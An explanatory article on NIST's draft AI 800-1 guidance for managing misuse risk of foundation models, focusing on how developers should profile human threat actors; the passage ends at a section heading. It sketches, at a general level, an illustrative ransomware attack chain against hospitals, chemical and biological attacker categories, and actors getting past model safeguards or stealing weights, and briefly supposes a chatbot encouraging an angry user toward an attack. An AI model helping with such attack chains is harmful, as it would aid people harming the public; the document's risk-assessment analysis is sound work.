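# Threat-actor profiling in NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models

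## What the NIST drafts are and why they ask who the attacker is

NIST AI 800-1 is a set of draft U.S. guidelines for companies that build large, general-purpose AI models. It describes how to foresee, measure and reduce the risk that someone will deliberately use such a model to cause serious harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote the guidelines. It is a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute released two drafts for public comment, both titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024, 2025). In both, it asks developers to write threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model, what steps they would take, how the model would help them and what harm could result.

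The phrase "dual-use foundation model" comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order defines it as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model with safeguards still meets the definition. The NIST guidelines also cover harms that are already common, such as sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented, but they don't cover accidents.

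### Mandate and publication

Biden's executive order directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines that would enable developers to red-team their models, which means having a group play the attacker to test whether a model's safeguards hold. The order specifically mentioned guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models, and the institute wrote AI 800-1 in response. The draft appeared on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* (2024) described the contents as voluntary best practices and gave the public until 9 September to comment.

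Before the second draft came out, Biden also tasked the institute by name, in a National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024, with issuing guidance for developers on how to test, evaluate and manage the risks of these models. The second draft was published on 15 January 2025, after more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society had commented on the first, and was open for comment until 15 March. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main additions: an appendix on ways of measuring misuse risk, two long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, changes for developers who release their models openly, and advice for other companies in the supply chain.

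Neither draft is binding. The institute added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence of the second draft, where the first had said only "guidelines". In both drafts, it tells developers that a given practice may not suit their case and they may use another if they document it and explain why it works at least as well.

### What has become of the drafts

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out, but the consultation continued. NIST was still inviting comments on its website on 4 February, and *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a submission from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, is dated 14 March. The revocation removed only part of the second draft's legal basis, because the draft also rests on the memorandum and on the National AI Initiative Act, a statute that a president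 cannot revoke by order. The guidelines had never bound any developer, so losing the order mainly made them less likely to be completed.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its duties changed. According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows US technology policy, they include evaluating adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and representing US interests against burdensome foreign regulation. The center continued to test American models and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

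The center was renamed a second time in 2026. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. In early November the center had an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed.

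A web search on 4 December 2026 found no final version of AI 800-1. As of December 2025, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert tracker of technology regulation, listed no step after the comment period closed. In June 2026, NIST's news list still carried the second draft. Whether NIST has formally withdrawn the document is unconfirmed.

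The one candidate to succeed AI 800-1 is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first public draft numbered SP 2400-801. CAISSI asked for comments on it on 24 November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February. NIST has begun to issue AI reports in a 2400 series. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as SP 2400-102; earlier editions were numbered AI 100-2. By the same pattern, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801. But uplift, meaning the help a model gives to the person using it, is only one topic in AI 800-1, and no NIST statement has come to light saying that the new draft replaces the old one. The second draft of AI 800-1 therefore remains the latest known text of the guidance, and it is almost two years old.

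### How the guidance is laid out

Both drafts have the same four levels. Each objective is an outcome to aim for, and its practices are suggested ways to achieve it. Each practice has recommendations on how to carry it out well. The fourth level, documentation, consists of records that would let a reader tell whether and how the developer did the work. In the second draft, for example, the objective of identifying misuse risk includes the practice of creating threat profiles before training begins. One recommendation is to draw on real data, case studies or expert opinion when creating the profiles. The documentation is the list of profiles, an explanation of how the developer chose them and judged their coverage adequate, and a plan for updating the list.

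The seven objectives kept their order between the drafts, though the institute reworded all of them.

| | First draft (July 2024) | Second draft (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk |
| 2 | Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk |
| 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
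| 4 | Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments |
| 5 | Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments |
| 6 | Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse |
| 7 | Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices |

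Threat profiles belong to the first objective, but much of the rest of the guidance depends on them. In the second draft, the developer also uses them to judge how much harm someone could do with a stolen model, and must be able to show which test tasks it ran for each profile. If a profile describes the wrong attacker, the developer will therefore run the wrong tests.

The two drafts differ on who might see a developer's threat-actor profiles. In the first, NIST described documentation as information a developer could share with the public or with selected parties. In the second, it also allowed for internal record-keeping and suggested that a developer might share sensitive details only with national security authorities. A company could therefore follow the second draft and publish very little about the attackers it had in mind.

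### Why the attacker matters

The institute explains in the introduction to both drafts that misuse risk depends only partly on the model. It also depends on malicious actors' motivations, resources and constraints, and on society's defences against them. The institute therefore wants developers to consider the attacker as well as test what the model can do.

*Misuse risk* is the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. The second draft's glossary treats risk as a combination of the harm's probability and size. The probability of deliberate harm depends on whether anyone wants to cause it and could do so. A *threat actor* is a person, group or state that might use the model to cause harm. The institute uses this term throughout, but the glossary has no entry for it.

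The institute points out that harm to the public usually requires an actor to complete a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. The others may require physical infrastructure, a means of distribution or work with real materials. Some actors also already have tools that serve them better than a foundation model would, and existing controls on dangerous materials may affect the real-world risk much more than the model does. For these reasons the institute limits the second draft to *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what actors can already do with other tools.

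Marginal risk differs between actors even when the model's ability is the same. In a footnote to the second draft, the institute notes that a criminal organization and a nation state might use automated discovery of software vulnerabilities in different ways, so each needs its own threat profile. The footnote gives no further detail, but suppose the criminals have nobody who can find new flaws in software. A model that finds them would give the group an ability it lacked, perhaps enough to break into hospitals or small firms for ransom. A state's intelligence service may have employed specialists for years. It would gain speed or volume, or possibly nothing, unless the model finds flaws that the specialists miss. A developer cannot tell from a single test score for "vulnerability discovery" which of these situations it is in.

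Always assuming the most capable attacker would be a cautious way to secure a model against theft, but it can mislead a developer estimating marginal risk, because the most capable actor often has the least to gain. A model that adds nothing to a state weapons programme could still greatly help a small group with poor training. The institute seems to have had this in mind in the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, which suggests paying particular attention to how a model lowers barriers for less sophisticated actors.

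### The difficulty of imitating an attacker

In both drafts, the institute warns that an attacker is harder to reproduce in a test than to describe on paper. The first draft states that assessing misuse risk "requires realistically profiling threats", which is hard because malicious actors may spend more time than evaluators do and may have infrastructure or niche expertise that the evaluators lack. Imitating them faithfully may also be too dangerous or plainly unethical, since it could mean making a volatile substance or harming real people. The parallel passage in the second draft omits the wording about realistic profiling but warns, if anything more bluntly, that organizations may not have the capacity to simulate an attacker's resources, time or access accurately.

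Writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, Abbate and Lekas welcomed the first draft's clarity about the challenges and listed the difficulty of profiling malicious actors as one of them.

Evaluators therefore work with substitutes, and several of the guidance's basic terms refer to them. Before a model exists, the developer looks at a *proxy model*, a deployed model similar enough to the planned one to help predict its misuse. A red team plays the attacker and tries to get around safeguards. An *uplift study* compares volunteers' performance on a task with and without a model's help. The institute sees a particular use for studies of people working with a model, because many tasks do not divide neatly between human and machine, and for those tasks only the performance of the two together is directly meaningful.

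*Elicitation* is the work evaluators do to get a model's best performance, through better prompts, added software tools or further training. It matters because a determined attacker would do the same work, possibly for longer. If evaluators stop after a week and the attacker would have continued for months, the test understates the danger. In the second draft, the institute asks developers to allow for any such gap when they interpret results. Tests can also overstate the danger, since early, low-effort benchmarks may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic testing fails to confirm.

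Some of the information a developer would need to do better is secret, such as how an attacker might build a chemical or biological weapon. The institute acknowledges that developers may have neither the experts nor access to them. In the chemical and biological appendix, it says that government agencies know more about actors and past incidents and can supply developers with suitable threat profiles. CAISI's agreements with developers may offer a channel for this, since they provide for testing in classified settings, but Edwards describes government evaluators examining companies' models, which is different from telling companies which actors to worry about.

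## What a threat profile must contain in each draft

NIST changed what a threat profile should contain between its July 2024 and January 2025 drafts. In the first draft, the developer records which of the model's abilities are worrying, who might misuse them and what those people would do with the model. In the second, the developer traces the attack through to the harm, including the steps the model does not help with. Both drafts recommend these contents but do not require them.

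### The required fields

In Practice 1.1, the first practice in the July 2024 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks the developer to specify the relevant capabilities of concern for each threat profile, the actor or actors who might use them to cause harm, and the malicious tasks those actors might accomplish with the model. The draft's glossary defines a *capability of concern* as an ability that risks enabling malicious behaviour that would seriously harm public safety, but it has no entry for "threat profile".

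For the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute dropped "capability of concern" and wrote a glossary entry for "threat profile". It also changed the profile's fields and moved them to Practice 1.2. The glossary entry doesn't quite match Practice 1.2, so the table shows both.

| | First draft, Practice 1.1 | Second draft, Practice 1.2 | Second draft, glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Actor or actors who might use the capabilities of concern to cause harm | Actor or actors who may misuse the model | Actor or actors who might use the model to cause this type of harm |
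| Attack | Malicious tasks the actor might accomplish with the model | The chain of tasks required to bring about the harm | Malicious tasks the actor might accomplish with the model |
| Model's part | Relevant capabilities of concern | Relevance of the model's capabilities to each task | Ways the actor could use the model to accomplish the task |
| Harm | No field | The harm or harms the model could help the actor cause | The mechanism by which the task could cause harm |

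The second draft's biggest addition is the chain of tasks. A first-draft profile can end at the point where the model stops being useful, even if the attacker still has most of the work to do. In the second draft, the developer has to list those remaining tasks and say whether the model helps with each.

The first draft covers harm in a separate step, Practice 1.2, where the developer uses each finished profile to assess how the misuse would affect public safety if it succeeded. A developer that wrote the profiles but put off this assessment would have a list of abilities, people and tasks with no stated consequences.

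### One profile written both ways

The criminals in the earlier example, who have nobody able to find new software flaws, could be a ransomware group, which locks an organization's files and demands payment to unlock them. The details that follow are illustrative.

Under the first draft, the profile could consist of just a capability of concern (finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them), an actor (a ransomware group with no vulnerability researchers), and a malicious task (producing a working exploit for software that hospitals use).

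Under the second draft, the actor stays the same, but the developer also has to set out the chain and the model's relevance to each part of it:

| Task | Relevance of the model |
|---|---|
| Find a flaw in software that hospitals use | High: nobody in the group can do this now |
| Write code that exploits the flaw | High, for the same reason |
| Get from the first machine to the hospital's main systems | Moderate: the group has done this before, but a model could make it faster |
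| Lock the patient records and the backups | Low: the group already rents software that does this |
| Negotiate and collect the ransom | Low: a model could improve the messages, but moving the money depends on the group's contacts |

The last field is the harm. Here it would be cancelled operations, delayed treatment, and the cost of the ransom and the recovery.

An evaluator could do more with the longer version. For the two tasks rated high, the useful test is whether people like these can succeed at all with the model's help, and for movement through the network, it is how much time the model saves. The evaluator probably doesn't need to test the last two tasks. The chain also shows where a defence outside the model would work. For example, a hospital with backups the group cannot reach could recover from the attack however good the exploit was. The stated harm gives the developer something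 to estimate, since a "working exploit" causes no harm until somebody uses it.

The two versions differ even more when the actor changes. In the first draft's fields, a foreign intelligence service might have almost the same profile as the ransomware group, apart from the name. Its chain would look quite different, because the service would want to stay hidden and copy data, and would have no ransom to collect.

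Neither draft's threat-profile fields include the actor's skills, money or time. The example mentions that the group has no vulnerability researchers, but a developer could fill in the actor field with just "criminals". In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute brings up motivation, willingness and capacity only in the next practice, where the developer estimates risk.

### The glossary's different definition

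The second draft's glossary defines "threat profile" differently from Practice 1.2, so a developer who read only the glossary would write a different document. The glossary profile starts from "the malicious task(s) that the threat actor might accomplish using the model". The first draft's list of fields uses almost the same words, so the institute may have carried them over when it rewrote the practice. This wording covers only what the actor does with the model. In the ransomware example, a developer following the glossary could describe the exploit, how the group would use the model to write it, and how locked records stop a hospital from treating patients, but leave out the rest of the chain.

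Including the tasks that the model does not help with matters most when the developer estimates how likely the harm is. In Practice 1.3, the developer accounts for existing barriers, such as limits on access to physical resources, and for society's readiness to defend itself. Those barriers often affect these tasks. If the profile omits them, the developer has to work them out again at the next stage or, more likely, overlooks some and judges the attack easier than it is.

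The choice of definition also affects how complete a developer's record of its tests looks. A single test of exploit-writing could seem to cover the ransomware group if the profile follows the glossary, but under Practice 1.2 a reader would also expect evidence about moving through the network, or an explanation of why there is none. Two developers could both follow the second draft and still publish lists of profiles that can't be sensibly compared.

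The glossary is a better guide than Practice 1.2 on one point, because it has the developer explain how the harm comes about rather than only name it. A full chain of tasks would usually show this, but some chains are very short. When someone generates a sexual image of a real person and posts it, for example, most of what there is to explain is how the image hurts that person. The second draft also defines "threat profiles" more loosely, in the text of the first objective, as shorthand for the possible ways malicious actors might use the model to cause harm. A single sentence would meet that definition. The sensible course is to follow Practice 1.2, because the risk assessment needs its contents, and to add the glossary's explanation of how the harm comes about.

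### Listing threats before or after forecasting abilities

In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft, the developer lists threat profiles, assesses their impact, and then estimates the planned model's capabilities of concern by comparing it with existing models. The second draft moves the capability estimate to the start. In Practice 1.1, the developer surveys evidence from proxy models. In Practice 1.2, it writes profiles based on the capabilities it expects, and in Practice 1.3 it assesses their risk. The first draft also uses the term "proxy model", but mainly for an older model whose test results the developer might be able to reuse if the new model performs much like it across many tests.

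The first draft's order is slightly circular. An ability is a capability of concern only if it could enable serious harm, so a developer needs an attack in mind before it can fill in that field. This is not a problem for familiar attacks, and the institute names several, including chemical and biological weapons, automated cyber operations and sexual images of children.

A developer who starts from threats tends to miss abilities that nobody has yet connected with an attack. Suppose a planned model will be unusually good at imitating one person's writing over months of correspondence. If no profile mentions impersonation, the developer has no reason to forecast that ability. The developer will not catch it in the later estimate either, because that estimate covers only capabilities of concern and is based on similar models in which those capabilities have already been measured. The institute's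 main remedy is to consult outside experts, who might experiment freely with a model to find uses the developer had not thought of. Starting from threats can also waste effort on detailed profiles for abilities the model is unlikely to have.

Starting from deployed models has the opposite weakness. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends prioritizing evidence from widely deployed and widely studied models, and collecting information on how common misuse is and how well safeguards work. Frequent misuse leaves plenty of evidence, but a careful attacker running a downloaded model on private computers leaves very little, and an attack that nobody has managed yet leaves none. A developer that builds its list from this evidence will probably do well on fraud and crude hacking, but it could miss a rare attack with thousands of victims. It will also miss anything the new model can do that its predecessors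 could not.

The second draft offers some protection against this. Developers can look at models that are much more or much less powerful than the planned one, and if a weaker model already presents a risk, they should prioritize measuring that risk. They can also let experts try checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and they can test more often when a forecast is uncertain. But the developer writes its profiles before training, and checkpoints exist only once training has begun, so whatever the experts discover has to go into a later version of the list.

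A developer could reduce both problems by making one list from known threats and another from predicted abilities, then looking for entries that appear on only one list. The institute calls risk management iterative in both drafts, which allows this comparison, but it does not suggest making it.

### From thresholds to mitigations

Under Practice 2.1 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft, the developer defines a *risk threshold* for each threat profile as part of deciding what level of misuse risk it considers unacceptable. The developer considers how much the model would reduce the cost of the malicious task, how many more actors could accomplish it, and how far the model would increase the task's scale or quality. It then weighs the risks against the model's benefits.

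Under guidance later in the draft, if the risk of theft puts a planned model beyond these thresholds, the developer should adjust or halt development until it has dealt with the problem. Before release, the developer should document why it thinks the deployment's risks fall within them.

Under Practice 2.1 of the second draft, the developer matches each ability it expects the model to have with suitable mitigations, such as filtering the training data or limiting who can use the model. The practice has no thresholds. The U.S. AI Safety Institute still refers to "risk tolerances", which are a kind of limit, but these now belong to the organization as a whole rather than to the individual profile.

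Under the first draft, the developer could set a strict threshold for the ransomware group, which has more to gain from the model, and a looser one for the intelligence service. Under the second, the developer plans mitigations for vulnerability discovery, the ability both actors use. This is often reasonable, because a filter that blocks exploit-writing blocks it for everybody, and developers rarely know which kind of attacker is using the model. But a developer thinking only about abilities could easily miss that checking users' identities before giving them access might stop a small criminal group and do little against a state with convincing cover identities.

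Setting a threshold also commits a developer before it sees the test results. Without one, a developer can see a worrying result and then decide that its mitigations are good enough. The institute does ask for evidence that the planned mitigations are adequate, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) welcomed the second draft's fuller guidance on weighing benefits against risks. But an outsider still could not learn from the required documentation how much risk from a given actor would make the developer stop.

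*Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* (Schuett, Williams, Buhl et al., 2024) makes a good case for relying less on risk thresholds, because estimates of risk are still too unreliable to settle whether a developer should release a model. The five researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, preferred *capability thresholds*, under which a developer releases a model only if it lacks certain abilities or adequate mitigations are in place. Evaluators can check an ability more reliably than they can estimate the probability of an attack. Risk thresholds would still be used, mainly to decide where to set the capability thresholds.

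The second draft adopts half of this idea. It pairs abilities with mitigations but does not call for developers to specify in advance how strong an ability must be before it requires mitigations. The researchers' version would have kept a direct role for profiles. The researchers said that most developers write profiles first, then use uplift studies and risk thresholds to define tiers of capability, and they wanted NIST to recommend something similar.

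### Evidence, experts and sharing

The second draft gives more guidance on what to base profiles on. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends using real data, case studies or expert opinion, and including what the developer has learned about misuse of proxy models. For the ransomware profile, this might mean reading reports of past attacks on hospitals to see which tasks took the attackers longest. However, the recommendation lists data, case studies and expert opinion as alternatives, so a developer could meet it with expert opinion alone.

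The second draft would also make it harder to find out who the experts were. In the first draft, the documentation for profiles includes a description of any internal and external experts and their role in developing the profiles. The second draft replaces this description with a plan for updating the list. The plan is useful, since the first draft says only that developers should "maintain" their profiles. But a cyber profile written by people who have investigated ransomware attacks deserves more trust than one written by a policy team, and without the description of experts, a reader of the documentation may be unable to tell which it is.

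The examples also became narrower. In the July 2024 practice on profiles, the known risks are weapons, automated cyber operations and sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. The January 2025 practice mentions only weapons and automated cyberattacks. The guidance still covers sexual images, but a developer working from the examples might not write a profile for this misuse, even though it could easily document it with real cases.

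Practice 7.2, on disclosure, now mentions threat profiles explicitly. The institute recommends sharing information about them with other companies in the supply chain and with the public, to build common knowledge and save resources. A small developer could then adapt someone else's ransomware profile instead of commissioning its own. A footnote allows exceptions for classified or highly sensitive details. Schuett and colleagues had likewise counted detailed threat profiles among the material that could endanger the public, and suggested preparing several versions of a safety document for different audiences.

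Practice 7.2 of the first draft also recommended disclosing the list of profiles, but its purpose was to make developers accountable. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore recommended that the recipients be independent of the development process and free to report failings publicly. The second draft drops the independence condition and gives the purpose as advancing the science of AI safety. A developer can satisfy the second draft by exchanging profiles with its competitors, who may not want to criticize them.

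### What commenters asked for in 2024

Commenters who discussed threat profiles wanted more detail about them. *A Response to NIST AI 800-1*, published by the US research organization RAND on 19 September 2024, was the most direct, suggesting that developers need more specific recommendations on threat profiles, risk thresholds and bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws.

The second draft does part of what RAND asked for on threat profiles. It includes the chain of tasks, the glossary entry, and appendices that describe kinds of actor, among other things. It adds one recommendation on bounties, to consult the norms of existing programmes in the software industry. The institute removed the recommendation on thresholds that RAND had wanted it to make more specific.

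No particular change can be attributed to RAND or anyone else. In its Federal Register notice requesting comments on the second draft, NIST described the draft as including changes based on earlier comments, and NIST (2025) said in its announcement that outside input had "meaningfully strengthened" the guidelines. Neither statement links a comment to a change in the profiles. The AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations but does not say which.

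The AI Alliance complained that NIST expected developers to measure threat profiles without explaining how to write or prioritize them. The second draft includes more guidance on writing them, but its main text still has no method for ranking them. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse helps a little by suggesting that developers concentrate on the profiles most relevant to the model's capabilities. The alliance also wanted NIST to name the risk areas developers should focus on, although the first draft had already named the main ones.

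Commenters also often asked the institute to include marginal risk. Both the alliance and the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* pointed out its absence from the first draft. That draft did not use the term, but developers assessing a profile's impact were already supposed to compare the model's help with the other resources available to the actor. The institute uses the term in the second draft.

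The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that works on science policy, also found that the first draft had no structured way to explore the full range of misuse scenarios and gave too little direction on comparing a planned model with existing ones. The second draft gives much better guidance on comparison, including which proxy models to prefer and what evidence to collect about them. Outside the appendices, it still has no procedure for working through possible attacks and identifying any the developer has missed. For now, the developer just explains why it thinks its list is broad enough, as under the first draft.

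The federation wanted the guidance to consider "available affordances" too, meaning the resources and opportunities for action that a system has in its surroundings. So did *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. This field would have been useful because a chatbot that can only answer questions would help the ransomware group in very different ways from an AI system that can run code on a network, even if both used the same model. Practice 1.2 mentions neither affordances nor systems in which several AI agents work together. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had warned that misuse could spread from one agent to the next in such systems. A developer could describe either case in the chain of tasks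 if it thought to do so.

Some commenters doubted whether developers could do this work well. SIIA, the trade group for which Abbate and Lekas wrote, wanted the institute to recognize the limits on mapping misuse risk and to label practices as "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. The institute did not adopt the label, but it acknowledged in a new footnote that the state of the science may make some objectives difficult to achieve fully.

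Schuett and colleagues responded to the same uncertainty by proposing a new recommendation that developers validate each profile and its estimates through uplift studies, monitoring after release and threat modelling. In the ransomware example, an uplift study might show that people without vulnerability research experience still cannot produce a working exploit, in which case the developer would lower the "high" ratings in the chain. The second draft has no such recommendation. Its closest equivalent is a documentation item comparing past risk assessments with the actual impact of proxy models, where that information is relevant and accessible.

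The researchers also thought that developers of less capable models should be able to write fewer and less detailed profiles. The main text makes no such distinction. But in the chemical and biological appendix, the U.S. AI Safety Institute says that detailed profiles are mainly necessary when a model may advance what malicious actors can do with chemical or biological agents, and that a comparison with proxy models will usually be enough in other cases.

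## Describing the actors' goals, resources and skills

Under Practice 1.2, a developer's description of the actor can be as brief as "criminals". The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives more help in the second draft's two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse, and sorts attackers differently in each. The other harms the guidance covers have no appendix, so a developer concerned about nuclear weapons or sexual images of children has to devise its own categories.

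### Chemical and biological actors

In the chemical and biological appendix, the institute first separates states from non-state actors. States often have several expert scientists, extensive resources and specialized facilities, and may have strategic national objectives. Non-state actors usually have less money and expertise. The institute suggests three types of them as illustrations:

- an organized violent group with several members, some funding and possibly access to suitable facilities
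- an individual with advanced scientific training, such as a PhD in a relevant branch of biology or equivalent experience
- a lone actor or small group that intends harm but has limited expertise and resources

The developer can then assess each actor on four dimensions. Scientific expertise includes laboratory experience, people the actor can ask for technical help, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing the work and rarely write down. Time includes the actor's own deadlines and outside pressures. Access to materials covers facilities, suppliers and money. The last dimension is the actor's ability to obtain AI models and use them well, for example by building software tools around a model, training it further on private data, getting past its safeguards or stealing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

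The institute doesn't rate its own actor types on these dimensions. Its short descriptions give only the following:

| Actor | Expertise | Time | Materials | Use of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Several expert scientists | Not stated | Extensive resources, specialized facilities | Not stated |
| Organized violent group | Not stated | Not stated | Some funding, possibly facilities | Not stated |
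| Individual with scientific training | PhD or equivalent | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Lone actor or small group | Limited | Not stated | Limited | Not stated |

The actor types don't include time or skill with AI models, and developers need to know both. For example, two biologists with the same degree belong to the same type. If one has a few free weekends and asks a chatbot questions, while the other has two years and can train a downloaded model on research papers, the second could get far more help from the same model.

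The types also overlap. A violent group could recruit a trained scientist, and together they would be more dangerous than either alone. The description of the trained individual omits whether that person works in a laboratory and so already has equipment and materials. A developer that copies the three types unchanged will miss these cases.

Separating skill with AI models from skill in biology is useful because people may have one without the other. How a developer describes the actor also affects how much it spends on protection. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, basic access restrictions and identity checks can manage many chemical and biological risks by keeping out unsophisticated actors. Developers may not need the strongest protection for model weights unless their threat assessment finds a risk from sophisticated actors with large resources. A developer that leaves states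 out of its profiles can therefore justify cheaper security, so its reasons for leaving them out deserve scrutiny.

The institute also suggests considering researchers who cause harm by accident because they lack safety expertise or oversight. This is odd in guidance that otherwise excludes accidents, and the actor categories don't fit people who mean no harm.

### Cyber actors

Cyber attackers are too numerous and varied for a developer to predict what each one will do, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute thinks developers can't ignore the differences between them. It recommends grouping actors who carry out similar activities, since they might misuse a model in similar ways. The grouping uses two factors that network defenders already use: motivation, which is the main purpose of the attack, and sophistication, which is the actor's access to the expertise and resources needed for more tailored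 and effective techniques.

The main division is between hackers associated with a nation state and criminals who want money. A developer can divide each group further by sophistication and specific aim. Some attackers use custom-built tools or *zero-day* exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, while others use ready-made tools and simpler ways to break in. Criminals may demand ransoms or steal intellectual property, and state hackers may spy or commit sabotage. The institute also lists other actors, including groups that sell zero-days or access to hacked networks, ideologically motivated "hacktivists", and individuals who want to cause harm.

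The ransomware group in the earlier example would count as a financially motivated actor of low sophistication, and the intelligence service as a highly sophisticated state actor engaged in espionage. But sophistication combines money and skill, which affect marginal risk differently. The institute notes that zero-days are still relatively expensive on the grey market. If two ransomware groups both lack researchers, a model that finds such flaws would mainly save money for a rich group that could have bought one, but would give a poor group an ability it could not otherwise get. A developer that records only "low sophistication" for both groups would miss this difference. The chemical and biological dimensions handle this better because they list expertise and financial resources separately.

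Some attackers also fit on both sides of the main division, between criminals and states. The institute cites WannaCry, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that demanded ransoms in 2017, as one of the costliest past attacks. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. A developer might class the attackers as criminals if it sorted by motive, but would class them with the states if it sorted by sponsor.

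### Why the two domains need different categories

The evidence available in each domain probably explains much of the difference between the U.S. AI Safety Institute's two schemes, though the institute doesn't compare them itself. Many people attack computers every day, and defenders have spent years recording who they are, what they want and how they work. The institute can therefore refer developers to public catalogues of attackers' techniques and to advisories on particular groups. For chemical and biological attacks, it lists the shortage of historical data as one of the main challenges. With so few past attackers to sort into groups, it makes sense to start from what a person would need to carry out an attack.

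Making a dangerous agent requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and an actor who lacks any of these may fail however strong the motive. Cyber attackers depend much less on physical work. The institute points out that once they automate an activity, they can repeat it without waiting for people to act in the physical world. The main limit on them is often whether an attack is worth the effort, which depends on what they want. A ransomware group might ignore a small dental practice that could pay very little, but attack a thousand such practices if a model automated most of the work. The institute suggests using economic models of cybercrime to find targets like these.

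Some of the chemical and biological dimensions would also be useful for cyber actors, who have deadlines too and some of whom are much better than others at using AI models. The institute doesn't group cyber actors by either of these traits. It discusses an actor's expertise and the resources the actor would spend on a particular task only later in the cyber appendix, when the developer is working out which model abilities matter.

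### When a detailed profile is needed

Describing actors in this much depth takes experts' time. In the chemical and biological appendix, the U.S. AI Safety Institute reserves it mainly for models that may advance "the frontier" of what malicious actors can do. For other models, an existing framework or a comparison with a proxy model will usually be enough.

In the institute's example of such a comparison, laboratory uplift studies have found that model A gives significant help with making viruses. If model B scores much lower than model A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, model B's developer might conclude, without describing any actors, that the risk from model B is manageable.

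The comparison still depends on the people in the study of model A. If they were novices, the result is weak evidence about a trained biologist who needs help with just one difficult step. Model B could also score well below model A and still help enough to matter. A low score is less reassuring if anyone can download model B and train it further while model A is available only with safeguards.

It is also unclear whose frontier the institute means. If the frontier is the most that any malicious actor can do, only help to states and the best-equipped groups would count. A model that brought a lone actor up to the level of a trained biologist would not move that frontier, although the institute suggests elsewhere in the appendix that developers might concentrate on less sophisticated actors. It is safer to assume that each type of actor has its own frontier, and to write a detailed profile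 if the model could move any of them. A sentence or two about each type should be enough for this first check.

The cyber appendix has no similar exemption, so the developer of a modest model can rely only on the institute's general advice that implementation may vary with a company's size and resources.

### What the actor wants

The cyber appendix defines groups by their goals, but none of the four dimensions in the chemical and biological appendix covers goals. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that non-state actors may have different motivations from states, but it doesn't describe those motivations.

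This appendix discusses motive mainly as a barrier to misuse, alongside technical and operational barriers. Some people may never have thought of using a biological weapon, or may believe it would be too difficult. Others may hold back because of psychological reluctance, international norms or fear that investigators will identify them. A model could weaken these barriers by making a complicated process seem manageable or reducing the need for collaborators.

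A chatbot that encouraged an angry person and broke a daunting plan into simple steps could increase the risk of misuse without revealing anything secret. A test of the model's scientific knowledge would miss this effect, so it is valuable to consider how a model changes users' confidence and motivation. The institute suggests that uplift studies could measure these changes in participants.

But a barrier describes only how willing an actor is to attack, not what the actor hopes to achieve, which affects the whole attack. A group that wanted to kill as many people as possible might prefer a contagious disease. A group fighting for territory might avoid one, because it could infect the group's own supporters. An extortionist may only need to convince a government that the weapon exists. All three could have the same money and training, yet want very different help from a model. The institute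 lists scenarios with different outcomes, such as starting an epidemic or releasing a chemical in a crowded place, but doesn't connect them to types of actor, so the developer has to decide who would want which outcome.

In the cyber appendix, by contrast, the institute describes what attackers want but hardly mentions what deters them. Fear of being identified can deter hackers too, particularly those working for a state that expects retaliation. A model that made attacks harder to trace could attract people who have so far avoided hacking, and a developer who groups only existing attackers by motive would have no profile for them.

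Under the main text, developers consider motivation only after they have written the chain of tasks, even though a different goal might have changed that chain. It would be better to add two lines to the actor field from the start, one on what the actor would count as success and one on what might deter them.

### Two graded scales

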